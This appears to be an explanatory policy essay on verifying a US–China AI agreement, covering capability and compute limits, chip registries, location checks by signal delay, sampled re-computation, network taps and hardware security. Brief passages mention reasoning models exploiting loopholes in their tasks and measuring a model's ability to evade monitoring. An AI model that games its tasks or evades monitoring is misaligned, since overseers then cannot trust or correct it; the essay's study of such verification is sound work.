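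Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a way to measure progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training phase and before any later training. The model assigns a probability, p, to the word fragment that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and:

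**perplexity = e^loss**

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, a score where lower is better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI measures this loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. The fall is equivalent to perplexity dropping from 2.69 to 2.14, or to the typical probability that the model gave to the correct fragment of code rising from 37% to 47%.

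A limit on perplexity avoids the main weakness of a FLOP limit, because it covers better algorithms that lower the loss even if they use no extra compute. For this reason, the commentator Tenobrus, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers perplexity much better than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but objects that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, where higher is better:

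| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers could also change their loss figures by adjusting the training process or the test format. If a limit covered only pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Scher and colleagues note that models trained to reason are especially prone to exploiting loopholes in their tasks.

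Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. By contrast, OpenAI's two essays include no outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief.

Governments that distrust each other would find a capability limit much harder to check than a FLOP limit, because counting chips would not be enough. They would need access to the other side's model and confidence that it had not hidden a better one. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so the figures are not comparable. The governments would need a common test that neither side's developers had seen.

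A FLOP limit can also stop a run before it starts, while a full test of a model's abilities has to wait until at least part of the training is over. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Their draft therefore uses both methods. Officials would test models from monitored runs and lower the FLOP limits if those models were stronger than expected.

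If the United States and China accepted the same limit on model capabilities, the leader would reach it first and have to stop, and the follower could then catch up. The United States would lose its lead in models but keep its larger stock of chips, so China would still have to worry about how quickly the United States could exceed the limit if it broke the agreement.

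## Finding and counting the chips

How quickly a country could break out of an agreement depends partly on how many chips it has that nobody else knows about. The parties would therefore have to count each other's chips accurately enough that any they missed could not do much harm.

### How many chips could go missing

An H100 training with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. The table applies this speed to hidden stocks of different sizes. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by servers and cooling.

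| Hidden H100s | Power use | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 5 months |

If the chips used 8-bit numbers and ran at half of peak speed, all these times would be 60% shorter, so 16 H100s would reach the limit in two years.

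The same calculation in reverse gives the number of chips that inspectors can afford to miss:

**tolerable hidden chips = FLOP of the forbidden run ÷ (speed per chip × seconds until discovery)**

If inspectors need a year to discover a hidden site, 79 H100s are enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents on its territory, so inspectors would have to count 99.996% of them to rule out such a run. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40,000 hidden chips, so counting 98% would be enough to rule it out, or 92% if inspectors could find any hidden site within 90 days.

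A count could prevent a secret run on the scale of today's leading models, but it could not enforce the 10²⁴ limit by itself, because nobody is likely to count chips to within a few thousandths of a per cent. The tolerable number of uncounted chips also shrinks as algorithms improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, that number would fall from 40,000 to about 4,400 in two years.

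Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

Outside estimates are far too imprecise for this purpose. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled into China spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 30 times the tolerable 40,000.

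### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip registry is a database of every AI chip's serial number, owner and location. It would start with chip factories' production records, which inspectors could compare with each factory's equipment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines.

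Counting the silicon wafers a factory processes sets only a rough limit on its chip output, because the factory can lie about its yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large processors, and the factory reports that 36 of them work when 42 do. It can divert six chips from every wafer, so about 1,700 wafers would give it 10,000 unrecorded chips. To prevent this, inspectors would have to see the test results and watch the factory destroy its rejects.

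A completely secret chip factory is less likely than the misuse of a declared one. An advanced plant is hard to hide because it is large, uses a lot of power and needs machines from a handful of suppliers. Misusing a declared plant would be easier, since one that makes phone processors can often make AI chips with the same process.

After production, the registry would have to record every change of owner, and front companies make this difficult. Huawei allegedly used them to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia. Thieves probably take far fewer chips, but an owner could falsely report chips stolen after moving them to a secret site.

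When chips arrive at a data centre, the operator would confirm their serial numbers. Inspectors could then seal the racks with numbered tags that show whether anyone has opened them, as the IAEA does with containers of nuclear material.

The registry should remove a chip only after inspectors have seen it destroyed. If a country with 2 million chips retired a quarter of them each year and kept 2% of those it claimed to have scrapped, it would gain 10,000 hidden chips a year.

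The largest gap in the count is chips sold before any registry existed. Five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they could list their chips fairly quickly. The other 29%, about 5 million H100-equivalents, belongs to many smaller owners and includes the smuggled chips. Buyers of smuggled chips have good reason not to report them, so the US government might have to promise not to punish those who do.

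### What other countries can see for themselves

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect violations. The first five in the table are national technical means, which a state can use without the other side's permission:

| Method | What it could reveal | How a state could evade it | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake | Nobody's |
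| Energy monitoring | Unexplained power use | Put the data centre inside a power station | Nobody's |
| Customs data | A surge in chip imports | Use domestic or older chips | Nobody's |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies | Nobody's |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Keep the staff small and closely watched | Nobody's |
| Data-centre inspections | The number and type of chips | Hide chips or falsify logs | The inspected state's |
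| Chip-factory inspections | Output and chip design | Hide production lines | The inspected state's |
| Inspections of AI developers | Code and training records | Move the work to an unregistered organisation | The inspected state's |
| Location tracking | Chips that have moved | Alter the chip or fake its location | Chipmakers' |
| Reporting by the chip | Forbidden uses | Alter its built-in software, or split the work between sites | Chipmakers' |

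Power use roughly indicates how large a site must be before outsiders notice it. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, which takes high-voltage lines, a large substation and rows of cooling units. Analysts should be able to find it in satellite images even if its owner calls it something else. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 14 megawatts. A satellite could still photograph the building and measure its heat, but analysts would struggle to tell it from a factory or an ordinary data centre. A thousand chips could fit into an existing university or office building without changing its appearance much.

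Electricity records have similar limits. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 970 megawatt-hours, as much as 90 American homes use in a year. A run the size of Grok 4's would use 500 times as much, which would be far harder to attribute to something else. Wasil and colleagues also expect energy data to reveal only large violations.

For sites of intermediate size, the purchase of the chips is easier to notice than the heat they give off. At about $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $250 million, and a bank or customs office might question an order that large from an unknown company. Watching for such orders would not work for chips that Huawei sold inside China. Spies and intercepted messages can expose a site of any size, but no government can count on having a source in the right place.

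An agreement could make chips easier to find and count by banning concealment. The START nuclear treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and other technical means of verification. A chip agreement could similarly ban underground data centres and disguised cooling systems, so that finding either would reveal a violation before anyone had counted the chips.

### Declarations, inspections and informants

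Each party would give the others a list of its sites and chips, which they would compare with what they already knew. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the chips. If 1% of the chips on a large site's list were missing, checking 300 serial numbers would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Inspecting a sample of listed sites does not reveal unlisted ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly visiting its declared sites. The agency's members later drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it.

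A chip agreement would need challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice wherever it suspects a violation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had this right since 1997 but are not known to have used it. Demanding one amounts to a public accusation, which can embarrass the accuser if inspectors find nothing. A yearly quota of inspections would avoid this problem. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of anything. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

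Inspecting at short notice matters even more for chips than for nuclear material, because uranium and plutonium leave traces that inspectors can find after someone has moved them, while an empty server rack does not show what it held. On the other hand, hidden chips, unlike a hidden bomb, need electricity to be of any use.

People who work at a secret site may be the best source of information about it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million. If each of a site's 200 staff had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87%, compared with 18% for a site with 20 staff. A government could also choose loyal staff and isolate them from outsiders, so Wasil and colleagues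 suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person.

Scher and colleagues would combine these methods with police and intelligence work in each member country. Local police could help find chips that a company was hiding from its government, but not chips that the government itself was hiding. The United States and China would have to rely on their own intelligence and on challenge inspections to find those.

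### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre every week, so several proposals would have chips report their own location. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak to reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading alternative, which measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal:

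1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in the processor, which proves its identity.
3. The server measures the delay and calculates how far away the chip could be.

**greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that its owner says is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip is within 500 kilometres, or within 750 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. Relaying the message to a chip in Shenzhen would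 only add to the delay.

In practice, cables take indirect routes and networks get congested, so a chip that is where it should be can look too far away. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers more than 1,250 square miles, which is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

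More servers close to data centres would improve accuracy. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This is very little compared with the value of the chips.

Smugglers could defeat the system in several ways. They could extract a chip's secret key and put it in a machine in Malaysia, which would then respond in place of a chip in China. They could also hack a landmark server, or never connect the chip to the internet. A missing response is a useful warning, but the chip may instead be broken or still in its box. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method gives limited information about chips during shipping and storage. This is a serious weakness, since Transformer reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit.

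CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* considers the most robust feasible system to be signal checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Avellar would use video inspections as an intermediate step but warns that an owner could fake the video with AI.

### The Chip Security Act

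Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting US chips to China. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The department could choose signal checks, but it could also settle for inspections or statements from companies.

The bill has not yet become law, but *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that the House had included it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act would give partner countries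 150 days to align their own controls.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version that a House committee passed in March. That version called for "periodic" audits, which would let a smuggler move chips back before a scheduled visit. It also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, instead of the original bill's 180 days. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection about predictable audits is sound and would apply equally to a treaty.

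In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, but acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

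Nvidia has since moved towards tracking chips on its own. On 30 November it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software tracks chips using signal delay and data from the servers, and covers more than 100,000 of them (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), about 2% of what Nvidia makes in a year. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

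A commercial objection is that foreign customers may distrust chips that report to Washington and buy Huawei's instead. Beijing has objected too. It questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20 in July 2025, two months after Cotton introduced the bill. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy said of the three bills together that disrupting supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

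Supporters reply that locating a chip does not require the power to switch it off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause under which the law would not require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. But China's suspicion that tracking could lead to more control has some basis, because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect.

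### Using the same tools in a mutual agreement

Avellar argues that officials could use export enforcement to test verification tools that international AI agreements may later need. Before any treaty relied on the signal checks, officials could learn how often the checks raise false alarms and how smugglers evade them.

But a treaty would require more of the system. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country. Under a mutual agreement, most American chips would be in the United States and most Chinese ones in China, so inspectors would have to establish whether each chip was at its declared site. An error of 20 miles is too large for that. Signal checks could show that a chip had moved a long way or stopped responding, but inspectors would have to confirm its exact site themselves. Huawei's chips would need the same feature as Nvidia's.

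A treaty would also require a change in who controls the system. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security run the landmark servers, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept this. Each government could instead run its own servers near the other's data centres. The secret keys are a harder problem, because if Nvidia kept copies, the US government could use them to make a hidden chip appear to be at its declared site, and China could do the same with Huawei's keys. Inspectors from both countries might therefore have to watch the factories install the keys, and would still need to inspect older chips in person.

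A full registry would also be a list of targets for a government planning sabotage. Satellites already reveal the largest data centres, but not the smaller ones. To protect the smaller sites, each party could hand over its list in encrypted form and unlock an entry only when inspectors chose that site. The other side would notice any later change to the list, so inspectors could still catch a false declaration without learning where every chip was.

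## Checking what the chips are used for

Inspectors with a complete list of chips would still not know what the chips were computing. A cluster of H100s can answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next, and the building looks the same from outside. Inspectors would have to tell these uses apart without seeing the model, its training data or the customers' messages, because no operator would show that information to a rival. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a method reasonable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

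Power use and similar measurements can suggest whether a site is training a model or running one, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a state that controls its own data centres could make the two harder to tell apart. Many proposals therefore have inspectors repeat some of the calculations.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this approach for checking rules on AI training, building on earlier work about how developers can prove that they trained a model. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. An operator that hands over a hash therefore commits itself to a record without revealing it. A check would go like this:

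1. While the chips work, the operator stores everything needed to repeat the work, including the model, the inputs, the outputs and the software settings.
2. A device calculates hashes of these records and sends them to the inspectors straight away. The operator keeps the records themselves.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The operator enters the data into a sealed facility that both sides guard. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes.
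5. The facility repeats the calculation. For inference, this means generating one answer again. For training, it means repeating a short stretch between two saved copies of the model.
6. The facility compares the result with the operator's record, checks that the work was legal and releases only the verdict.

Suppose a site is allowed to run only one approved model. The inspectors pick a hash from last Tuesday, and the operator supplies a question and an answer. If the approved model gives the same answer in the sealed facility, the chips did what the operator claimed. If the chips were training another model, the operator would have to find an approved calculation that produced exactly the data behind the hash.

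The operator might try to invent a harmless training history that ends in the same model. Shavit thought this would be very difficult but could not prove it, and researchers have fooled early versions of the check. Inspectors can add tests, such as confirming that the model started from random numbers, or that each saved copy performs better on the data it had supposedly just seen than on other data.

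In Shavit's design, software built into each chip saves part of the model at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Many older chips lack the security features this design needs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, instead proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. This approach should work with hardware that operators already own.

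### How many checks are enough

If a share f of the records hides a violation and the inspectors check k of them at random:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k**

Each check has a chance of 1 − f of missing the violation, and multiplying this by itself k times gives the chance that all of them miss. Cankaya applies the formula to different numbers of checks:

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records hide a violation | If 0.1% do |
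|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

If 1% of a country's chips are used for forbidden work, checking 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

This assumes that the operator cannot predict which chips or records inspectors will check, that inspectors choose from all of them, and that checking a violation always exposes it. If checks exposed only half of the violations they covered, 300 checks would give a 78% chance of detection, and inspectors would need about 600 to return to 95%. Inspectors cannot select chips at a secret site, so this method depends on an accurate count.

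Inspections with a 95% chance of catching violations that involve 1% of chips are enough to enforce some rules but not others. One percent of China's chips is about 20,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips would need two years to match Grok 4's training run, but only a day and a half to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. In a year, 79 chips could reach that limit, and inspectors would need about 76,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 79 among 2 million.

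Shavit estimated the staff needed to catch larger runs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. This assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

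Even uncertain detection can deter cheating. Cankaya notes that a government that wants to appear compliant will not cheat if the chance of exposure times the resulting loss exceeds what it hopes to gain. If the loss would be five times the gain, any chance of exposure above 20% is enough.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If hardware faults caused one honest record in 1,000 to fail its check, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system beforehand to learn which errors are common, and that they agree on how to investigate a mismatch until they can tell whether it was a fault or a deliberate violation.

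### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, describe six ways to detect violations:

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the work it did | The most direct evidence of what the chip computed | The rival may have designed the chip, and fixing a flaw may mean replacing it |
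| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data that chips exchange | They can fit existing chips | The most thorough versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate the total work from power use and similar signals | They can fit existing chips | They are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | States could start them soon | A few loyal people may keep a secret |
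| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | They are simple and familiar | Staff may lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | It needs no consent | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Combining verification methods can cover gaps that each would leave on its own. Repeating calculations shows whether declared work is genuine, but it doesn't detect work the operator left out. A power meter can help detect that undeclared work. If a site used enough electricity for 100 units of work and the operator declared only 90, inspectors would ask about the other 10.

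At a site as large as Colossus 2, power meters with a 5% margin of error could still miss the work of about 55,000 H100-equivalents. Running 40,000 for a year would be enough to match Grok 4's training run. Inspectors would need network taps or records from the chips to narrow that margin.

Staff can expose attempts to get around the technical checks. For example, an operator trying to alter a chip's design would normally need several people at the manufacturer to approve the change. Leading models also take many people to build. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many data-centre staff.

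If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 94% (1 − 0.4³). The real figure would be lower because some failures would happen together. For example, a small, loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually make all six layers work, but that until researchers make much more progress, a determined state could probably get around the technical ones.

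### The Oxford team's findings

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. States could already check an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to check, mostly because armed forces would not accept the inspections.

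Harack and colleagues base these conclusions on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses of AI.

Two proposed systems use hashes and later checks. In one, security features that some AI chips already have would produce the hashes, and in the other, new network equipment would. Both need a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where computers can test secret records without either side seeing them.

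Preparation time depends mostly on whether the chips have to change. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months. New features inside AI chips would take several years, because companies would have to design new chips and then sell enough to replace the older ones.

The cost of the network system is much less clear, and Harack and colleagues list it among the questions researchers still have to answer. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a system that cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1%. For 2 million chips at $25,000 each, 1% would be $500 million. Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues estimate $120 billion for 4 million H100s, which is a strong reason to prefer devices that fit existing chips.

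A few years is a long time in AI development, so the United States and China might want an agreement before the technical checks are ready. They would then have to start with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and add the technical checks as they became available.

### Watching the network

Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp traffic in Frankfurt. Under an AI agreement, a tap would send the inspectors only hashes of the data, and the operator would keep the data itself.

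For inference, Cankaya proposes dividing a data centre into groups of a few hundred chips and tapping every connection between a group and the outside. Each group can run a model by itself, so the tapped links carry little besides questions, answers and files. Training involves many more chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap on such links would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps could store only a random sample of the traffic.

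*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for the connection between a whole data centre and the outside world. The design provides raw evidence of what the chips did, but other methods would be needed to find undeclared chips and determine which work is legal. Inspectors would also have to guard against data leaving by another route. Cankaya thinks they could keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them.

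### Limiting the links between chips

An agreement could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the links between groups of chips. In a common form of training, the chips regularly exchange updates for the whole model, whereas a group of chips that only answers questions mainly sends out text.

For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a 1 GB/s link would take about 13 minutes, so a training run that needed 100,000 such exchanges one after another would spend more than two and a half years on them. The same link could carry text to a million users at once, at 50 word fragments per second each.

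Scher and Thiergart think that existing technology could probably enforce such limits, and that they would be harder to fake than other broad measurements of a chip's activity. But the limits work only while training needs much more communication than inference. If developers could train while exchanging a hundredth as much data, the two and a half years in the example would shrink to nine days.

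Choosing a limit on link speed is also hard, since DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s despite their slowed links. A limit meant to allow only inference would have to be far lower, and would also hinder scientific simulations that need many chips working together.

### Checks built into the hardware

Some AI chips already have two useful security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only if it has approved basic software. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while an agreed program works on it, and confirms with a digital signature which program ran. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test AI without exposing the model or the test questions.

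These features are not yet secure enough to check how a rival state uses its chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, says current versions offer limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip and generally cannot handle the largest models.

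Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put the checks in a separate secure processor. It would sit beside an AI chip or server, inside a case that resists tampering, and compare the data going in and out with the agreed rules. The device could report what it found or stop the chip from doing forbidden work.

A rival that gained control of a device that can stop chips might use it to shut down a country's AI. One safeguard would be to require several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, each country could issue the licences for its own chips and let its rival see every licence but not refuse any.

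The next table sets out how far each method had got by 2026:

| Method | Available now | Tests and research in 2025 and 2026 | Still a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating inference | Software that repeats a model's answers | Exact repetition of a small model's calculations | A system for frontier models that rival states would accept |
| Network taps | Commercial taps in finance and telecommunications | Engineers at Amodo Design compared ways to tap AI data centres | Taps that hash all traffic and satisfy both sides |
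| Link limits | Chips with slower links, such as the H800 | No known trial for an agreement | Limits that reliably separate inference from training |
| Confidential computing | Versions on some leading chips, and the earlier UK pilot | Proposals for handling the largest models | Versions that withstand a state with physical access |
| FlexHEGs | Some of the component technologies | Early research, after $4.1 million in grants in 2024 | The complete device |
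| Analog sensors | Ordinary power meters | First attempts to identify a chip's work from its power use | Measurements precise enough to reveal small violations |

### When the same calculation gives different results

AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 rounds the sum back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. Billions of such differences can change a model's answer even when the operator is honest.

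Shavit would accept results that are close enough, but this could let a cheater hide small changes. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that common inference software gives repeatable results if the operator records the right details, such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. The operator must also avoid certain operations whose order varies unpredictably.

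Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using software that imitates the original chip's rounding. The method is still slow, and frontier models are much larger. A facility that checked only a small sample could tolerate some delay, since it would have no customers waiting. Repeating training exactly is harder because small errors build up over many steps, so inspectors would probably have to keep accepting approximate matches for training.

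### Scattered training and reinforcement learning

A developer could split a forbidden run among many sites so that each did only a small part, and inspectors who looked at one site at a time might miss it. Shavit would treat all the operators in a country, or even the world, as a single operator and sample from all their chips together. This takes many more checks, and he thought it was probably feasible only for the largest runs. Small data centres also cannot be exempt if the parties want to enforce a low limit.

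Much of a reinforcement learning run can look like ordinary service to customers, because the model itself generates the answers that developers reward, and generating them is inference. The operator also cannot commit to the training data at the start, because they do not exist yet. Shavit left this problem unsolved.

The operator could instead commit to each batch of answers as the model produced it. Inspectors would check that the declared version of the model had generated the answers, and then repeat some of the training steps. At a site allowed to run only inference, they would check that the model never changed. But someone could still use the model's answers to train another model elsewhere, so inspectors would need records from the training sites too. An agreement with a FLOP limit would also have to count the computation used to generate the answers as part of the training run,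 or developers could do much of their training outside the limit.

Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for a banned purpose, such as the AI research that MIRI's draft forbids. The calculation itself would be legal, so someone would have to read what the model was working on. He suggests that an AI inspector in the sealed facility could do this and report only a verdict. Judging a request also requires context, since a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a criminal.

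Sampling is also much less effective when a few requests can do serious harm. If one request in a million broke the rules, inspectors would have to read about 3 million requests to have a 95% chance of finding a violation.

### Protecting secrets from the inspectors

The sealed facility would handle models and data that a rival would want to steal. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral site, possibly in a third country, because neither side would control it alone. Cankaya would put a small facility inside each operator's own data centre, so that secret data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. That seems easier for operators to accept, but the two sides would have many more facilities to guard.

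Even a verdict can leak information, because a malicious computer could report false errors in a pattern that encoded part of a secret, one bit at a time. Cankaya would therefore limit how many unexplained faults the inspectors' equipment may produce before an investigation starts. For military data, Harack and colleagues suggest delaying the check, though this would also give a cheater more time.

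Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed facility unnecessary. They let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. One system needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow to prove every request but may be fast enough to prove a sample. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could make about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all were valid, inspectors could be 95% confident that violations affected less than 0.028% of requests. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs.

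### Hardware that neither side trusts

The computers in the sealed facility also need chips, and neither China nor the United States would trust a checking device that used the other's processor. Taking a chip apart to look for hidden changes destroys it, and researchers have shown that some changes are almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

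Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could make simple devices together in an older chip factory, with both sides watching. Cankaya would avoid shared chips by having the United States, China and a third party each bring a computer from its own suppliers. All three computers would receive the same data and run the same check, and a verdict would leave the facility only if they agreed.

Both sides would have to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter that sends the same light signal down two fibres. Inspectors can examine these parts with a microscope because they contain no processor in which someone could hide instructions.

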